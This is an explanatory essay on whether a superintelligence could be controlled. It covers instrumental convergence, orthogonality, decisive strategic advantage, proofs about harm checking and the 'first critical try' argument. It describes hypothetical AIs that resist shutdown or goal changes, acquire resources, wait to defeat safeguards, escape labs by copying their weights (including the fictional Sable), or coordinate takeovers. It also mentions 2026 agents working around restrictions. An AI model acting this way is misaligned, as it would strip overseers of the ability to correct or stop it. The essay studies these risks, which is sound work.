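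Computer scientists have no such proof for 3-SAT, so they have relied on conjectures. The best known is that P does not equal NP. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the set of problems whose solutions a computer can check that quickly. 3-SAT is among the hardest problems in NP, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero.

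In October 2026 AI showed that this hypothesis is false. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in the running time of OpenAI's method is, up to a constant,

n × log log n / √(log n)

The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any constant c. Many other results had assumed the hypothesis and are no longer supported, including one that finding the largest group of mutual acquaintances in a network takes exponential time. Researchers soon published simpler refutations, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month after the first.

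The refutation has almost no practical effect so far. The fraction falls by only about half as the number of switches grows from a million to 10¹⁰⁰. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's method is faster than trying every setting only above 10^10000 switches, far more than any computer could store. P versus NP remains open. A method that took 2^√n steps for n switches would also refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but it would still need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps for a million switches.

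In 2026, OpenAI's AI proved the Unique Games Conjecture, confirming another suspected barrier. The conjecture implies that for many problems, no fast method can improve even slightly on the best known approximation, provided that P does not equal NP. Suppose someone wants to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number, and the proof means that no fast method can guarantee more unless P equals NP. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in January that a proof of the conjecture was ten to twenty years away.

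OpenAI also proved that L = RL = BPL, a result that Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses. This means that random choices add no power to computers with very little memory, so a superintelligence couldn't gain anything fundamental from randomness in that setting.

An argument that no mind could do something is only as reliable as the conjecture it rests on. Experts had built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis for 27 years, and it was wrong. But one of AI's major results in mathematics confirmed a proposed limit, so its success there doesn't mean that every such limit will be disproved.

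Even real barriers often matter less than they seem to, because, as Genewein and colleagues point out, they usually concern the worst case, and approximate methods can do much better in practice. Chip designers routinely solve versions of 3-SAT with many switches, because problems from real chips have patterns that a program can use. Similarly, finding the best possible design for a mind might be hopelessly hard, but a superintelligence only requires a design much better than the brain, which evolved through a process that doesn't select for the best possible design.

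### Where the ceiling might be

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that could stop an intelligence explosion. They run from the limits of reasoning itself down to the faults of a particular starting system:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. It could lose a game that started too heavily against it, and it couldn't reliably predict chaotic systems or other agents.
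- **Resources.** The solar system has one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. Expansion beyond it would be slow, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time, which is much slower than exponential growth.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some other design would.
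- **Training data.** Much of what people know is hard to put into words or depends on context, so it may be missing from the data.
- **The starting system.** An explosion could stall before any of these limits because of some weakness in the AI that began it.

The first three ceilings are probably far above the human level, given how much computation physics allows and how much today's chips can already do. The last three are harder to estimate. The limit on data is the most likely to fall near the human level, since people wrote most of the text that models learn from. It matters less where a machine can learn from its own attempts, as AlphaZero did.

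Genewein and colleagues note that we can't tell from the known limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. But even an AI that fell far short of omniscience could be far more capable than any person.

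## Why would a superintelligence be hard to control?

A machine can exceed human ability and still be easy to control. The best chess programs can beat any living player, yet their owners can close them at any time. People who expect a superintelligence to be different make three further claims, all of which critics have disputed: that its goals might conflict with ours, that those goals would give it reasons to resist correction, and that it would be powerful enough to succeed.

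### Could a brilliant machine have a foolish goal?

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and the thesis treats intelligence and goals like the axes of a graph, where a point can move along one without moving along the other. Many people feel that a superintelligence would be too wise to turn the Earth into paperclips, but the thesis implies that intelligence alone would not rule this out.

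Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals, and this skill can serve almost any goal. In one version of chess, for example, the aim is to lose all one's pieces. Programmers could turn a strong ordinary chess program into a strong player of this version largely by changing how it scores positions, and it would search just as many moves ahead. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system cannot hold complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

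The thesis is only about what is possible. Goertzel (2015) complains in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials* that writers on the subject often show that a terrible outcome could happen and then discuss it as if they had shown it to be likely. But Bostrom also thought that a simple goal, such as counting the grains of sand on a beach, would be easier to build into an AI than human values. That looks less certain now that leading models learn from human writing and can discuss human values at length, though a model that can describe good conduct doesn't necessarily aim at it.

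A machine that is better than people at every kind of thinking should also be better at thinking about ethics. Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that it could therefore examine and change its goals, as people sometimes do. They also argue that the orthogonality thesis holds only for the narrower skill of choosing the means to a given goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that nobody can judge a goal without a standard to judge it by. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge the switch by the number of paperclips, and by that standard switching is nearly always worse. It could understand a moral argument for switching perfectly and still have no reason to act on it. Häggström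 describes an exception in which a more powerful AI promises the machine 10¹⁷ paperclips if it changes its goal and threatens to destroy every paperclip it can find otherwise. He also leaves open whether there are objective moral truths that would motivate any mind that understood them.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) uses such exceptions to reject a strong version of the thesis, in which intelligence and goals can combine freely in every environment. The exceptions don't affect the weaker version, in which almost every combination is possible in at least one environment.

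Häggström's reply assumes a machine with one fixed goal that settles every other question. He doubts that people are like this, and nobody has shown that a trained neural network has to be. So the orthogonality thesis is a good reason not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals, but we can't use it to predict what goals a particular AI will have.

### Why different goals lead to the same subgoals

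We may be able to predict some of what an AI would do even if we don't know its final goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) argued, for example, that a robot that only plays chess would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess" unless its makers designed it very carefully.

Suppose that the robot's goal is to win as many games as it can in one year, and that it wins ten a day, or 3,650 in all. There is a one-in-five chance that its owners will switch it off for good after 65 days, which would cost it the remaining 3,000 wins. If the robot can work out the consequences of its actions, it can compare three plans:

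| Plan | Expected wins |
|---|---|
| Play chess and do nothing else | 3,050 |
| Spend ten days making sure that it stays on, then play | 3,550 |
| Do the same, spend another twenty days obtaining a second computer, then play on both | 6,700 |

The first figure is 3,650 minus one-fifth of 3,000. Plans that include survival and more resources win more games, so the robot would choose them even though it has no fear of death and no greed. The figures would be the same if its owners planned to make it play draughts rather than switch it off, because a robot that plays draughts wins no games of chess. It therefore has the same reason to prevent a change to its goal as to prevent being switched off. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds that money would help, since the robot could buy chess books and hire tutors.

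Bostrom generalised this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain subgoals because these improve the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The subgoals he lists are survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

In the same example, the thesis fails if the chance of a shutdown is below one in thirty, because the robot would lose more wins by preventing the shutdown than it would gain. It also fails if the robot only has to win games during the first 65 days, because a later shutdown would not reduce the number of wins that count. The thesis also requires that the robot be able to prevent the shutdown, and that its goal include nothing that counts against doing so, such as respect for its owners' decisions. Bostrom quotes Omohundro's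 definition of these "drives" as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

Limiting the goal doesn't always solve the problem. Bostrom imagines an AI that only has to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each count makes it very slightly more certain that it succeeded. This happens only if the AI tries to become as certain as possible, rather than stopping when it is 99% sure, and if recounting doesn't use up anything it values.

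### Does a machine need a survival instinct?

The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador think this fear projects human nature onto machines. In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, they argue that natural selection gave animals a survival instinct. AI didn't evolve that way, so its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. They add that the urge to dominate among elephants and orangutans seems to have more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

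This argument accepts the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence can serve any goal that people set, it can also serve a badly chosen one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues instead that intelligence and values can't be fully separated, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Someone who wants to dismiss the danger can't easily use both arguments, because if AI is unlike evolved creatures, the way those creatures' values and intelligence developed together is little guide to what an AI will value.

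LeCun and Zador debated the point online with other researchers, in an exchange preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, gave the example of a machine that has to fetch coffee. In the version Parlons Futur reproduces, Russell stresses that the machine has "no built-in survival instinct" and that its only goal is to fetch the coffee. It would still have a reason to avoid being shut down because, as LeCun paraphrased the argument, "a robot can't fetch you coffee if it's dead".

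Russell's answer refutes the claim that a machine without a survival instinct could have no reason to protect itself, but it doesn't show how far a real machine would go. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), points out that a person fetching someone a cup of coffee doesn't start by trying to accumulate all the world's resources. People take some care to stay alive on the way to the café, but they have many other goals, and a cup of coffee isn't worth extreme measures. An AI that had learned to pursue tasks as people do might show the same restraint. Mitchell's example applies less to an AI whose training rewarded finishing the task above everything else.

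The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further than Mitchell. He told Quanta Magazine that a machine could care about its survival only if it had something like a living body that it constantly had to maintain. He may be right about what caring requires, but the chess robot doesn't have to care about anything in that sense, because it chooses between plans only by how many games they would win.

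In *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, TurnTrout complains that everyone in the exchange failed to debate how likely it is that seeking power would be an AI's best strategy, or that an AI would learn to seek power in training. Thought experiments about an AI fetching coffee can't settle this, because the answer depends on the goals that training produces. The evidence now includes cases from 2026 in which AI agents worked around restrictions instead of stopping.

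### Would it have the power?

An AI with a reason to resist people is dangerous only if it can succeed. Bostrom calls sufficient power to do so a decisive strategic advantage, which in its broadest sense means the ability to disempower humanity if the AI tried. One AI might have this advantage alone, or several might have it together, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes four types. An AI could have such an advantage and never use it.

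Whether one AI could gain this advantage depends partly on the speed of an intelligence explosion. A three-month lead over a rival project might hardly matter at the old pace of progress, but if progress became ten times as fast, the same lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

Bostrom uses a comparison with gorillas to argue that greater intelligence can bring this kind of power. A gorilla is much stronger than a person, yet gorillas survive only where people leave them enough forest. Few people have anything against gorillas, but people cut down the trees because they want the land, and the gorillas cannot stop them. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) gives the same warning using chimpanzees.

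The comparison with gorillas shows that a species can lose control of its future to a more intelligent one that bears it no ill will. It doesn't show how quickly this could happen or whether a species that saw it coming could prevent it. One unarmed person in a forest has no control over gorillas. Humanity's power came from language, tools and cooperation, which built up over many thousands of years. Gorillas also didn't design people, choose what they learned or test them before letting them loose.

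LeCun objects that intelligence doesn't bring power even among people. He and Zador wrote that those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest. He later told the Financial Times, according to Business Insider, that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate", citing Einstein. But Einstein's lack of interest in ruling isn't evidence of what he could have done if he had tried. The instrumental convergence thesis also doesn't require a desire to dominate, since the chess robot has none.

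The objection is stronger as a point about ability. Clever people who want power often fail to get it, because power also depends on money, allies, position and luck. One reply is that people differ very little from one another compared with the range of possible minds. Bostrom remarks that the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, though their minds seem very different to us. We can therefore learn little from human politics about a contest with a mind much less like ours. By most definitions, a superintelligence would also be better than people at politics.

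A superintelligence couldn't do much without some way to affect the world. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that danger doesn't simply rise with capability. In assessing whether an AI could cause a catastrophe on its own, it also considers the AI's autonomy, access to outside systems, persistence and skill at strategy, and the weakness of the safeguards around it. People decide several of these factors, at least at first.

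Nielsen replies that people will probably give AI the access it needs. They already let guided missiles make life-and-death decisions and let trading programs move enormous sums. He says the Soviet Union designed its Dead Hand system to launch a nuclear counterattack automatically if an enemy killed the country's leaders. He also doubts that people could simply turn off a superintelligence that had become part of everyday life. A country that decided Facebook did more harm than good would struggle to shut it down because so many people and businesses depend on it. A superintelligence could be even harder to shut down because it might resist.

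Intelligence is not the same as power, which suggests that a newly built superintelligence wouldn't automatically be beyond control, and that the danger would grow as people connected it to more of the economy and came to rely on it. That gives them time to act, but they would have to do so while the machine was becoming more useful to them.

### Services instead of agents

The engineer K. Eric Drexler questioned whether anyone needs to build a superintelligent agent. In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, he described superintelligence as a large collection of AI services, each with a limited task. One service might design chips, another translate documents, and another develop new services on request. Together they could do whatever a single superintelligent agent could. They could also automate AI research, so AI could improve rapidly without any one system improving itself.

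A service with a limited task, a fixed budget and a deadline is like the chess robot that only has to win games for 65 days. Such a service gains little from surviving after it delivers its results, or from acquiring resources it can't use in time. If Drexler is right, people could have nearly all the benefits of superintelligence without creating anything that had much reason to resist them.

The main difficulty with Drexler's view is that customers may prefer agents. Nielsen expects personal assistants, trading systems and military robots to work better with more freedom to act, so companies would profit from providing it. Events since 2019 partly fit Drexler's view. Companies sell AI as a service, and much of its work consists of separate, limited requests. But they usually built one general model instead of thousands of specialised ones, and they now sell that model as an agent for tasks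 that take hours or days. Someone can also make an agent out of several limited services by connecting one that makes plans to others that carry them out.

Drexler's account shows that the case for expecting a loss of control depends on what people build. This is a good reason to prefer bounded systems where they can do the job, but it doesn't mean everyone will choose them.

### Would rival systems check one another?

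Another hope is that AIs of similar strength would stop any one of them from taking over, much as rival states limit one another's power. Bostrom accepted that competition could change his conclusions. An AI that arrived late might find others had already taken the available resources, and he thought rivalry between superintelligences would complicate their reasons for acting, in ways nobody yet fully understood. The leading AI companies are also closely matched at present, which makes it less likely that one system will pull far ahead.

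A balance of power among AIs might not protect people, just as human states checking one another for centuries has done little to protect gorillas. Nielsen expects that if no single organisation comes to dominate, several parties will build superintelligences with conflicting aims. He calls this "a recipe for disaster" unless there are much better ways of governing them.

The systems might not be independent, either. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that if important institutions rely on the same models or infrastructure, they may fail at the same time. AI companies train their models by similar methods on much of the same text, so a flaw in one model may well exist in its rivals. Competition between AIs would therefore protect people only if at least some of the strongest ones reliably acted in people's interests, which leaves the original problem of how to make an AI do that.

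### Can a program prove that another is safe?

These worries would matter less if engineers could find out whether an AI would do harm before running it. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* that no general procedure can determine this for every program. Their proof relies on Turing's result that no general method can determine which programs will run forever.

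Suppose that someone did have a perfect harm checker. It takes any program R and any input D and always gives a correct answer, yes or no, to whether running R on D would harm people. The contradiction then takes four steps:

1. Choose any program T and input I, where we want to know whether T ever stops.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on I, with no effect on the outside world, and then does something harmful. It reaches the harmful step only if T stops.
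3. Give the new program to the harm checker. If the checker answers "harmful", T stops. If it answers "harmless", T runs forever.
4. The checker has therefore told us whether T stops, and we could use it in the same way for every other program and input. Turing proved that this is impossible, so the perfect harm checker can't exist.

The proof doesn't depend on intelligence and applies equally to a checker for spreadsheets, if "harmful" means deleting a file. To apply it to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, on inputs as complicated as the state of the world. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the general problem of containing such a machine.

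The proof shows that no procedure can check the safety of every program, but it leaves open whether someone could prove that a particular program is safe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre that studies existential risk, draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict, and researchers have proved that far more complicated software, including an operating system, does what its designers specified. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about controlling AI, also notes that the result applies only to arbitrary programs.

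A machine that can run any program can still be predictable in practice. Alfonseca and colleagues cite Turing's point that a disciplined person with writing materials could in principle carry out any program by hand. But people don't choose their calculations at random, and others can often predict their behaviour well. CSER adds that engineers could in principle design an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs.

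The theorem also allows a checker that sometimes answers "I don't know". Such a checker could approve only the programs it can prove harmless and reject the rest. It would reject many harmless programs, but it would never approve a harmful one. Engineers need only one acceptable design to pass, and they can choose designs that are easier to check. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that people handle other undecidable problems with approximate methods, accepting a small chance of error.

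When an error might be catastrophic, it is fair to ask how small the chance of one would have to be. In an earlier version of the paper, Alfonseca and colleagues (2016) noted that people run billions of programs every day with no proof that the programs are safe, and that this works well enough. They doubted the same confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

That doubt comes more from practical difficulties than from Turing's theorem. To prove that an operating system is correct, engineers write down exactly what it should do and then reason about code that people wrote. For a superintelligence, they would need a precise definition of harm and an account of how the machine's actions would affect the world. If the machine resembled today's models, they would also have to reason about billions of trained weights instead of readable code.

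## Why might a single error be irreversible?

Engineers usually make a new kind of machine safe by building one, seeing what breaks and building a better one, rather than by proving it safe before they run it. Yudkowsky has argued for years that this method won't work for superintelligence, because at some point a failure would kill the people who needed to learn from it.

### The argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a well-known version of the argument that a single error could be irreversible in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (June 2022). He argued that an AI below a certain level of ability can fail without killing everyone, so people can learn from its failures. Above that level, in his view, an AI with the wrong aims would kill everyone on Earth. One of his examples of a dangerous AI is one that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on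 hacked computers. He called the first run of such an AI the "first critical try" and argued that it has to go right.

His standard for "right" was low. He would have settled for a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He expected that if people could go back four years after every disaster and try again, they would find out within a century which ideas worked. But he thought they had only one try and also faced a deadline, because about two years after the first developer became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to. He considered each limit extremely threatening on its own.

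*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, describes the same boundary as a gap between "before" and "after". Adler's review quotes the central passage. Before the gap, the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. After it, the AI must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but those ideas have to work after it, "on the first try". The book's website, in *Resources for Chapter 10*, defines the task as getting useful work from a superintelligence reliably and without a catastrophe, so building one and never switching it on would not count.

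In May 2026, Yudkowsky suggested the word "irretrievable" in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, because he thought people kept mistaking "one shot" for a claim he had never made. A project is irretrievable if its failure destroys the means of correcting it, which he illustrated with two space probes and a war.

### Two space probes and a war

By November 1982, NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years, and its battery was wearing out. To prepare for such problems, its designers had made the lander able to receive new software by radio. Engineers sent an update to stop the battery from discharging too far, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction. The engineers tried to work out where the antenna might be pointing, but they never regained contact.

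Yudkowsky uses this case to argue that having a way to fix mistakes doesn't make a project safe. Wings keep an aeroplane up, but it still has weight and falls if they stop working. The radio link let engineers repair the lander from Earth, but only while the link worked. For an AI, the equivalents would be an off switch or the ability to retrain it. Both are worth having, but an error that disabled them would leave people no better off than if they had never had them. One commenter on the post adds that the engineers were under some time pressure, since batteries of that type don't survive a complete discharge. Doing nothing could also have ended the mission.

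NASA lost contact with Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, in 1993, after 330 days of flight and three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. By Yudkowsky's account, the most likely cause was a valve that let fuel and oxidiser vapours leak into the feed lines, where they built up for eleven months and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber or a centrifuge, but no test on the ground reproduced eleven months in zero gravity. NASA also had experience from earlier probes and knew the relevant physics very well. The case is meant to show that even extensive knowledge can be insufficient when the real conditions are new.

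The war is the German invasion of France. In 1929 France began to build the Maginot Line, a chain of elaborate forts with gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days to get through the forest, and more probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans got through quickly, protected by aircraft, and France fell.

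Yudkowsky compares an irreversible error to gambler's ruin, in which someone who keeps betting everything eventually has nothing left to bet. A country can lose many battles and recover, but France couldn't go back to 1929 and build the Maginot Line differently. A project can also allow second attempts at some steps but not as a whole. In his more everyday example, a new shoe company can try one design after another, but it usually gets only one chance to become a successful business before the money runs out.

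The Maginot Line is the weakest of the three cases as history. Another commenter, relying on the military historian Bret Devereaux, points out that France built the forts to make Germany concentrate its attack in one direction, where the French army could meet it in a single decisive battle, mostly in Belgium, and avoid years of trench warfare. By this account, the forts served their purpose, but the army lost the battle. French leaders also misjudged what defeat would mean. They expected to lose some colonies and money, as they might have in the previous war, and did not foresee a long occupation of Paris. Someone else credits German technology, especially a new portable explosive that glider troops used to capture Eben-Emael, a Belgian fortress guarding a key bridge.

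Yudkowsky replied that French commanders had dismissed war games that pointed to the danger in the Ardennes, and that this was enough to lose the war. The commenters' corrections change our view of what France got wrong, but not of whether it could undo the mistake. A harder objection from the comments is that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. When two sides each get a single attempt, one of them usually succeeds, so having only one try can't be what makes failure likely.

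In all three cases there were also people left to recover from the loss. NASA sent more probes to Mars. France's allies fought on and helped liberate it in 1944. A mistake that killed or disempowered everyone would leave nobody able to recover from it.

### What Yudkowsky does not claim

On this argument, an AI that needed months to gain control could still succeed if people needed years to respond. Similarly, the French could watch the German army cross the border one battalion after another, but they couldn't rebuild their defences before the last battalion had crossed.

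Yudkowsky accepts that experiments teach us something. Without earlier probes, Mars Observer would probably have failed much sooner. He also accepts that people could survive many mistakes with a superintelligence, as long as none was bad enough. He denies ever having thought that researchers could derive a safe AI from pure mathematics, though many people inferred this from the mathematical papers that the institute he co-founded used to publish.

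People often answer him with a plan, such as having rival AIs keep one another in check or using today's AIs to help align tomorrow's. He has separate objections to these plans. His point here is only that, although a good plan makes failure less likely, nobody could try another if it failed badly enough.

With so much set aside, the remaining claim is hard to deny, but it is much weaker than Yudkowsky's overall view that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone. Several critics in the comments say he tends to treat "we must get it right the first time" as if it implied "we can't learn much beforehand". His defenders answer that he has always asked whether people will learn enough, and never said they would learn nothing. Either way, the second claim needs its own evidence, and it depends on how much of what people learn from weaker AI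 applies to stronger AI.

### How likely is failure?

Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. If the water contains a deadly poison, the drinker won't learn from the mistake, so the first sip is in a sense a critical try. Nobody worries about this, because poison is so unlikely. By definition, people can't learn from an existential catastrophe after it happens. The lack of a second chance makes failure worse, so caution is worthwhile at lower odds, but it isn't evidence of how likely failure is.

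One of Yudkowsky's commenters took this point further, arguing that if "one-shot" means only that extinction is permanent, calling AI a one-shot problem adds nothing to calling it an extinction risk. The same would be true of an asteroid heading for Earth.

A failed attempt to build a superintelligence could rule out another attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong aims could stop people from building a better one. By contrast, if a mission to deflect a distant asteroid fails, there may be time to launch a second before the asteroid arrives. I think this means that calling an error irreversible adds something to saying that it could cause extinction. An error could also be irreversible without causing extinction, for example if people permanently lost control. This argument doesn't establish how likely such a failure is.

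The record of first attempts in engineering is mixed. Carlsmith cites the Moon landing, which succeeded because engineers had learned enough in similar but less dangerous conditions. One of Yudkowsky's commenters, a former aerospace engineer, describes CubeSats, small satellites that universities often build from standard parts. Of those launched up to about 2009, roughly half never made contact or lost it within days. The failure rate later dropped to about 20%, largely because companies launched many copies of the same satellite and builders could buy parts that had already flown. These cases suggest that the chance of success depends heavily on how new the attempt is, though they don't give a figure for AI.

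Yudkowsky expects failure because he thinks AI developers understand their systems far less well than NASA understood Mars Observer. He compares them to alchemists, who had many recipes that worked but couldn't predict which new ones would. He adds that lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief can wait until there is enough to steal. An AI too weak to take over might behave well for the same reason. His pessimism depends mostly on these claims about understanding and deception, so someone who rejected them could accept everything he says about irreversible errors and still expect things to go well.

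In a comment on *Irretrievability*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project treats the "first" in "first critical try" as a matter of degree. The first rocket to reach orbit faces conditions that no rocket has faced before, while the eleventh flight of a proven space capsule differs from the tenth only in its passengers. A try is "critical" if failure would be unacceptable. People can therefore make a try safer by making it less of a first or less critical. To make it less of a first, they can test the AI in conditions that closely match the real ones and that it can't recognise as a test. To make it less critical, they can use monitoring, backup systems and rewards for AIs that cooperate, so that one bad AI doesn't lead to disaster.

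In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) doubts that there would be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first one able to take over. If ability rises in small steps, that first AI may closely resemble the last one that couldn't take over, and methods that worked on one may work on the other. Some AI would still be the first that could succeed, but the situation would be much less new. The danger is that a small change in the AI could bring a large change in its options.

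Adler objects to the other approach, which is to make the first try less critical. If developers plan to detect a badly aligned AI early and turn it off before it can escape, the detection and the shutdown have to work the first time. Adler admits to being torn about this, because extra safeguards seem like they ought to help. They should, at least if they fail independently. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten would then all fail together only one time in a thousand. But that calculation assumes the failures are accidental, and an AI that understood the safeguards might wait until it could defeat all three.

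### Which AIs could take over?

The first critical try comes when AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, the ability to disempower humanity if it tried. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AI chooses to do. Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AI could gain this advantage, and thinks people have a better chance of avoiding some than others.

| Type of advantage | What would be enough for a takeover | Can people avoid it? |
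|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries, with no help from other AIs | Plausibly, if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to every single AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs tries together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need AIs to guard against other AIs |
| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately within a short period | Harder still, because keeping the AIs from coordinating doesn't prevent it |
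| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power separately over a long period | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to notice and respond |

Preventing any single AI from being able to take over can lead to a situation where many AIs might do so together. A country might need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and a company might need another AI to supervise one it can't understand. People could delay this situation by relying more on defences they can check themselves and by preventing AIs from communicating in secret. Carlsmith expects that some group of AIs will eventually be able to take over together if development continues unabated.

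In the last two types, the AIs don't cooperate and may be fighting one another. One AI might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto computers in one country, and a second might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with the first escape before the second begins if the two are six months apart, but they may not have if the gap is only days. Independent AIs would be unlikely to choose the same week by chance, but they might all react to the same war or natural disaster, or to seeing the first AI's attempt.

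The types that are harder to avoid also require more to go wrong. One badly aligned AI is enough if it has a unilateral advantage, but the other types require many AIs to turn against people, and a few that stayed loyal might prevent a takeover or warn of one. This is less reassuring if the AIs are similar, since copies of one model would probably share its faults. Human society already lives with something like the coordination type. No one person could take over the world, but a large enough group could take over a country if its members all cooperated. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of our comfort about this comes from people's good motives and how much from other obstacles, which might not apply to AIs.

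### Why one success is not enough

An AI that could take over and doesn't has passed the first critical try. Its makers, or the AI itself, may then build a more powerful one, which has to pass as well. If each try carries the same risk and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

- P is the chance that at least one try fails.
- q is the risk of failure in each try.
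- n is the number of tries.

If each of 100 tries carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Keeping the total risk to 1% would require a risk of only about 0.01% per try. Kokotajlo guesses that a single critical try would have about a one-in-three chance of failing, even leaving aside competition between companies and how little anyone understands AI. With two such tries, the chance of at least one failure would be about 56%. He puts the chance of failure at 80% to 90% if companies race each other through an intelligence explosion, though this is a judgement rather than a calculation.

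The 63% figure assumes that the risk on each try is independent. Suppose instead that the method of aligning AIs has a 1% chance of containing a hidden flaw, which would show up the first time it mattered, and that without the flaw the method always works. Then 100 tries are no more dangerous than one, because if the first succeeds, the rest will too. Real risks would probably lie between these extremes. A success would be some evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it would work for an AI with a different design or much greater ability.

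People may also get better with practice. One commenter on *Irretrievability* notes that this helps in the long run only if the risk falls fast enough. If the nth try carries a risk proportional to 1/n, the risks add up without limit, and a failure is certain to come eventually. (Falling slightly faster than 1/n may not be enough either. The risks have to add up to a finite total, much as the times do in Ord's theorem about improvement loops.)

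The mathematics is less alarming than it sounds, because a failure that is certain eventually may take a very long time to happen. If the risk is 1% on the first try and 1% divided by n on the nth, the chance of at least one failure is only about 5% after 100 tries and 13% after a million. If the risk on the nth try is instead 1% divided by n², the chance of any failure never reaches 2%. The starting risk and the first few improvements therefore matter much more than whether the risks add up to a finite sum.

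The number of tries might also be small. Kokotajlo expects the series to end when AIs find a method of alignment that works for every later generation. Yudkowsky agrees that beyond some level a superintelligence could easily align its successor, but he thinks a large group of AIs at the level of human geniuses might not reach that level. Another commenter is more doubtful, and argues that it is much easier to build one AI that cares about people than to make sure, without a single mistake, that every later generation does too.

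A takeover attempt may be a critical try for the AI too. If the attempt fails, people might shut the AI down and become much more careful. But another AI could try later, perhaps having learned from the first. A series of clumsy failures could also make people complacent, if companies treated each one as an ordinary security problem and the repairs seemed to work. The risk from each new attempt would then rise instead of falling.

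### When does the first try begin?

The critical moment could come well before a company releases a new AI to the public, because an AI can act before then. During training, developers may let an agent use tools and run programs so that they can score the results. They then test it, and their own researchers often use it for weeks or months before customers do. An AI able to copy its weights to outside computers might get the chance at any of these stages.

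As Kraus describes it, the fictional takeover in Yudkowsky and Soares's book begins when an AI named Sable, which has only just finished training, gets around its safeguards, steals its own weights and runs a copy that nobody is watching. Kraus finds the story implausible, partly because Sable's makers do no real safety testing and the world has no meaningful regulation of AI. That criticism is fair, since companies do test their models, but a test run after training can't prevent something that happens during it.

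For this argument, "release" has to mean the first time an AI has both the ability to take over and the access it would need. A company could reach that point without launching anything, by giving an existing model a new tool, connecting it to more of the company's computers or running many more copies. It could also reach that point during training, as the model's weights change. Carlsmith warns that people won't necessarily know when the first critical try is under way.

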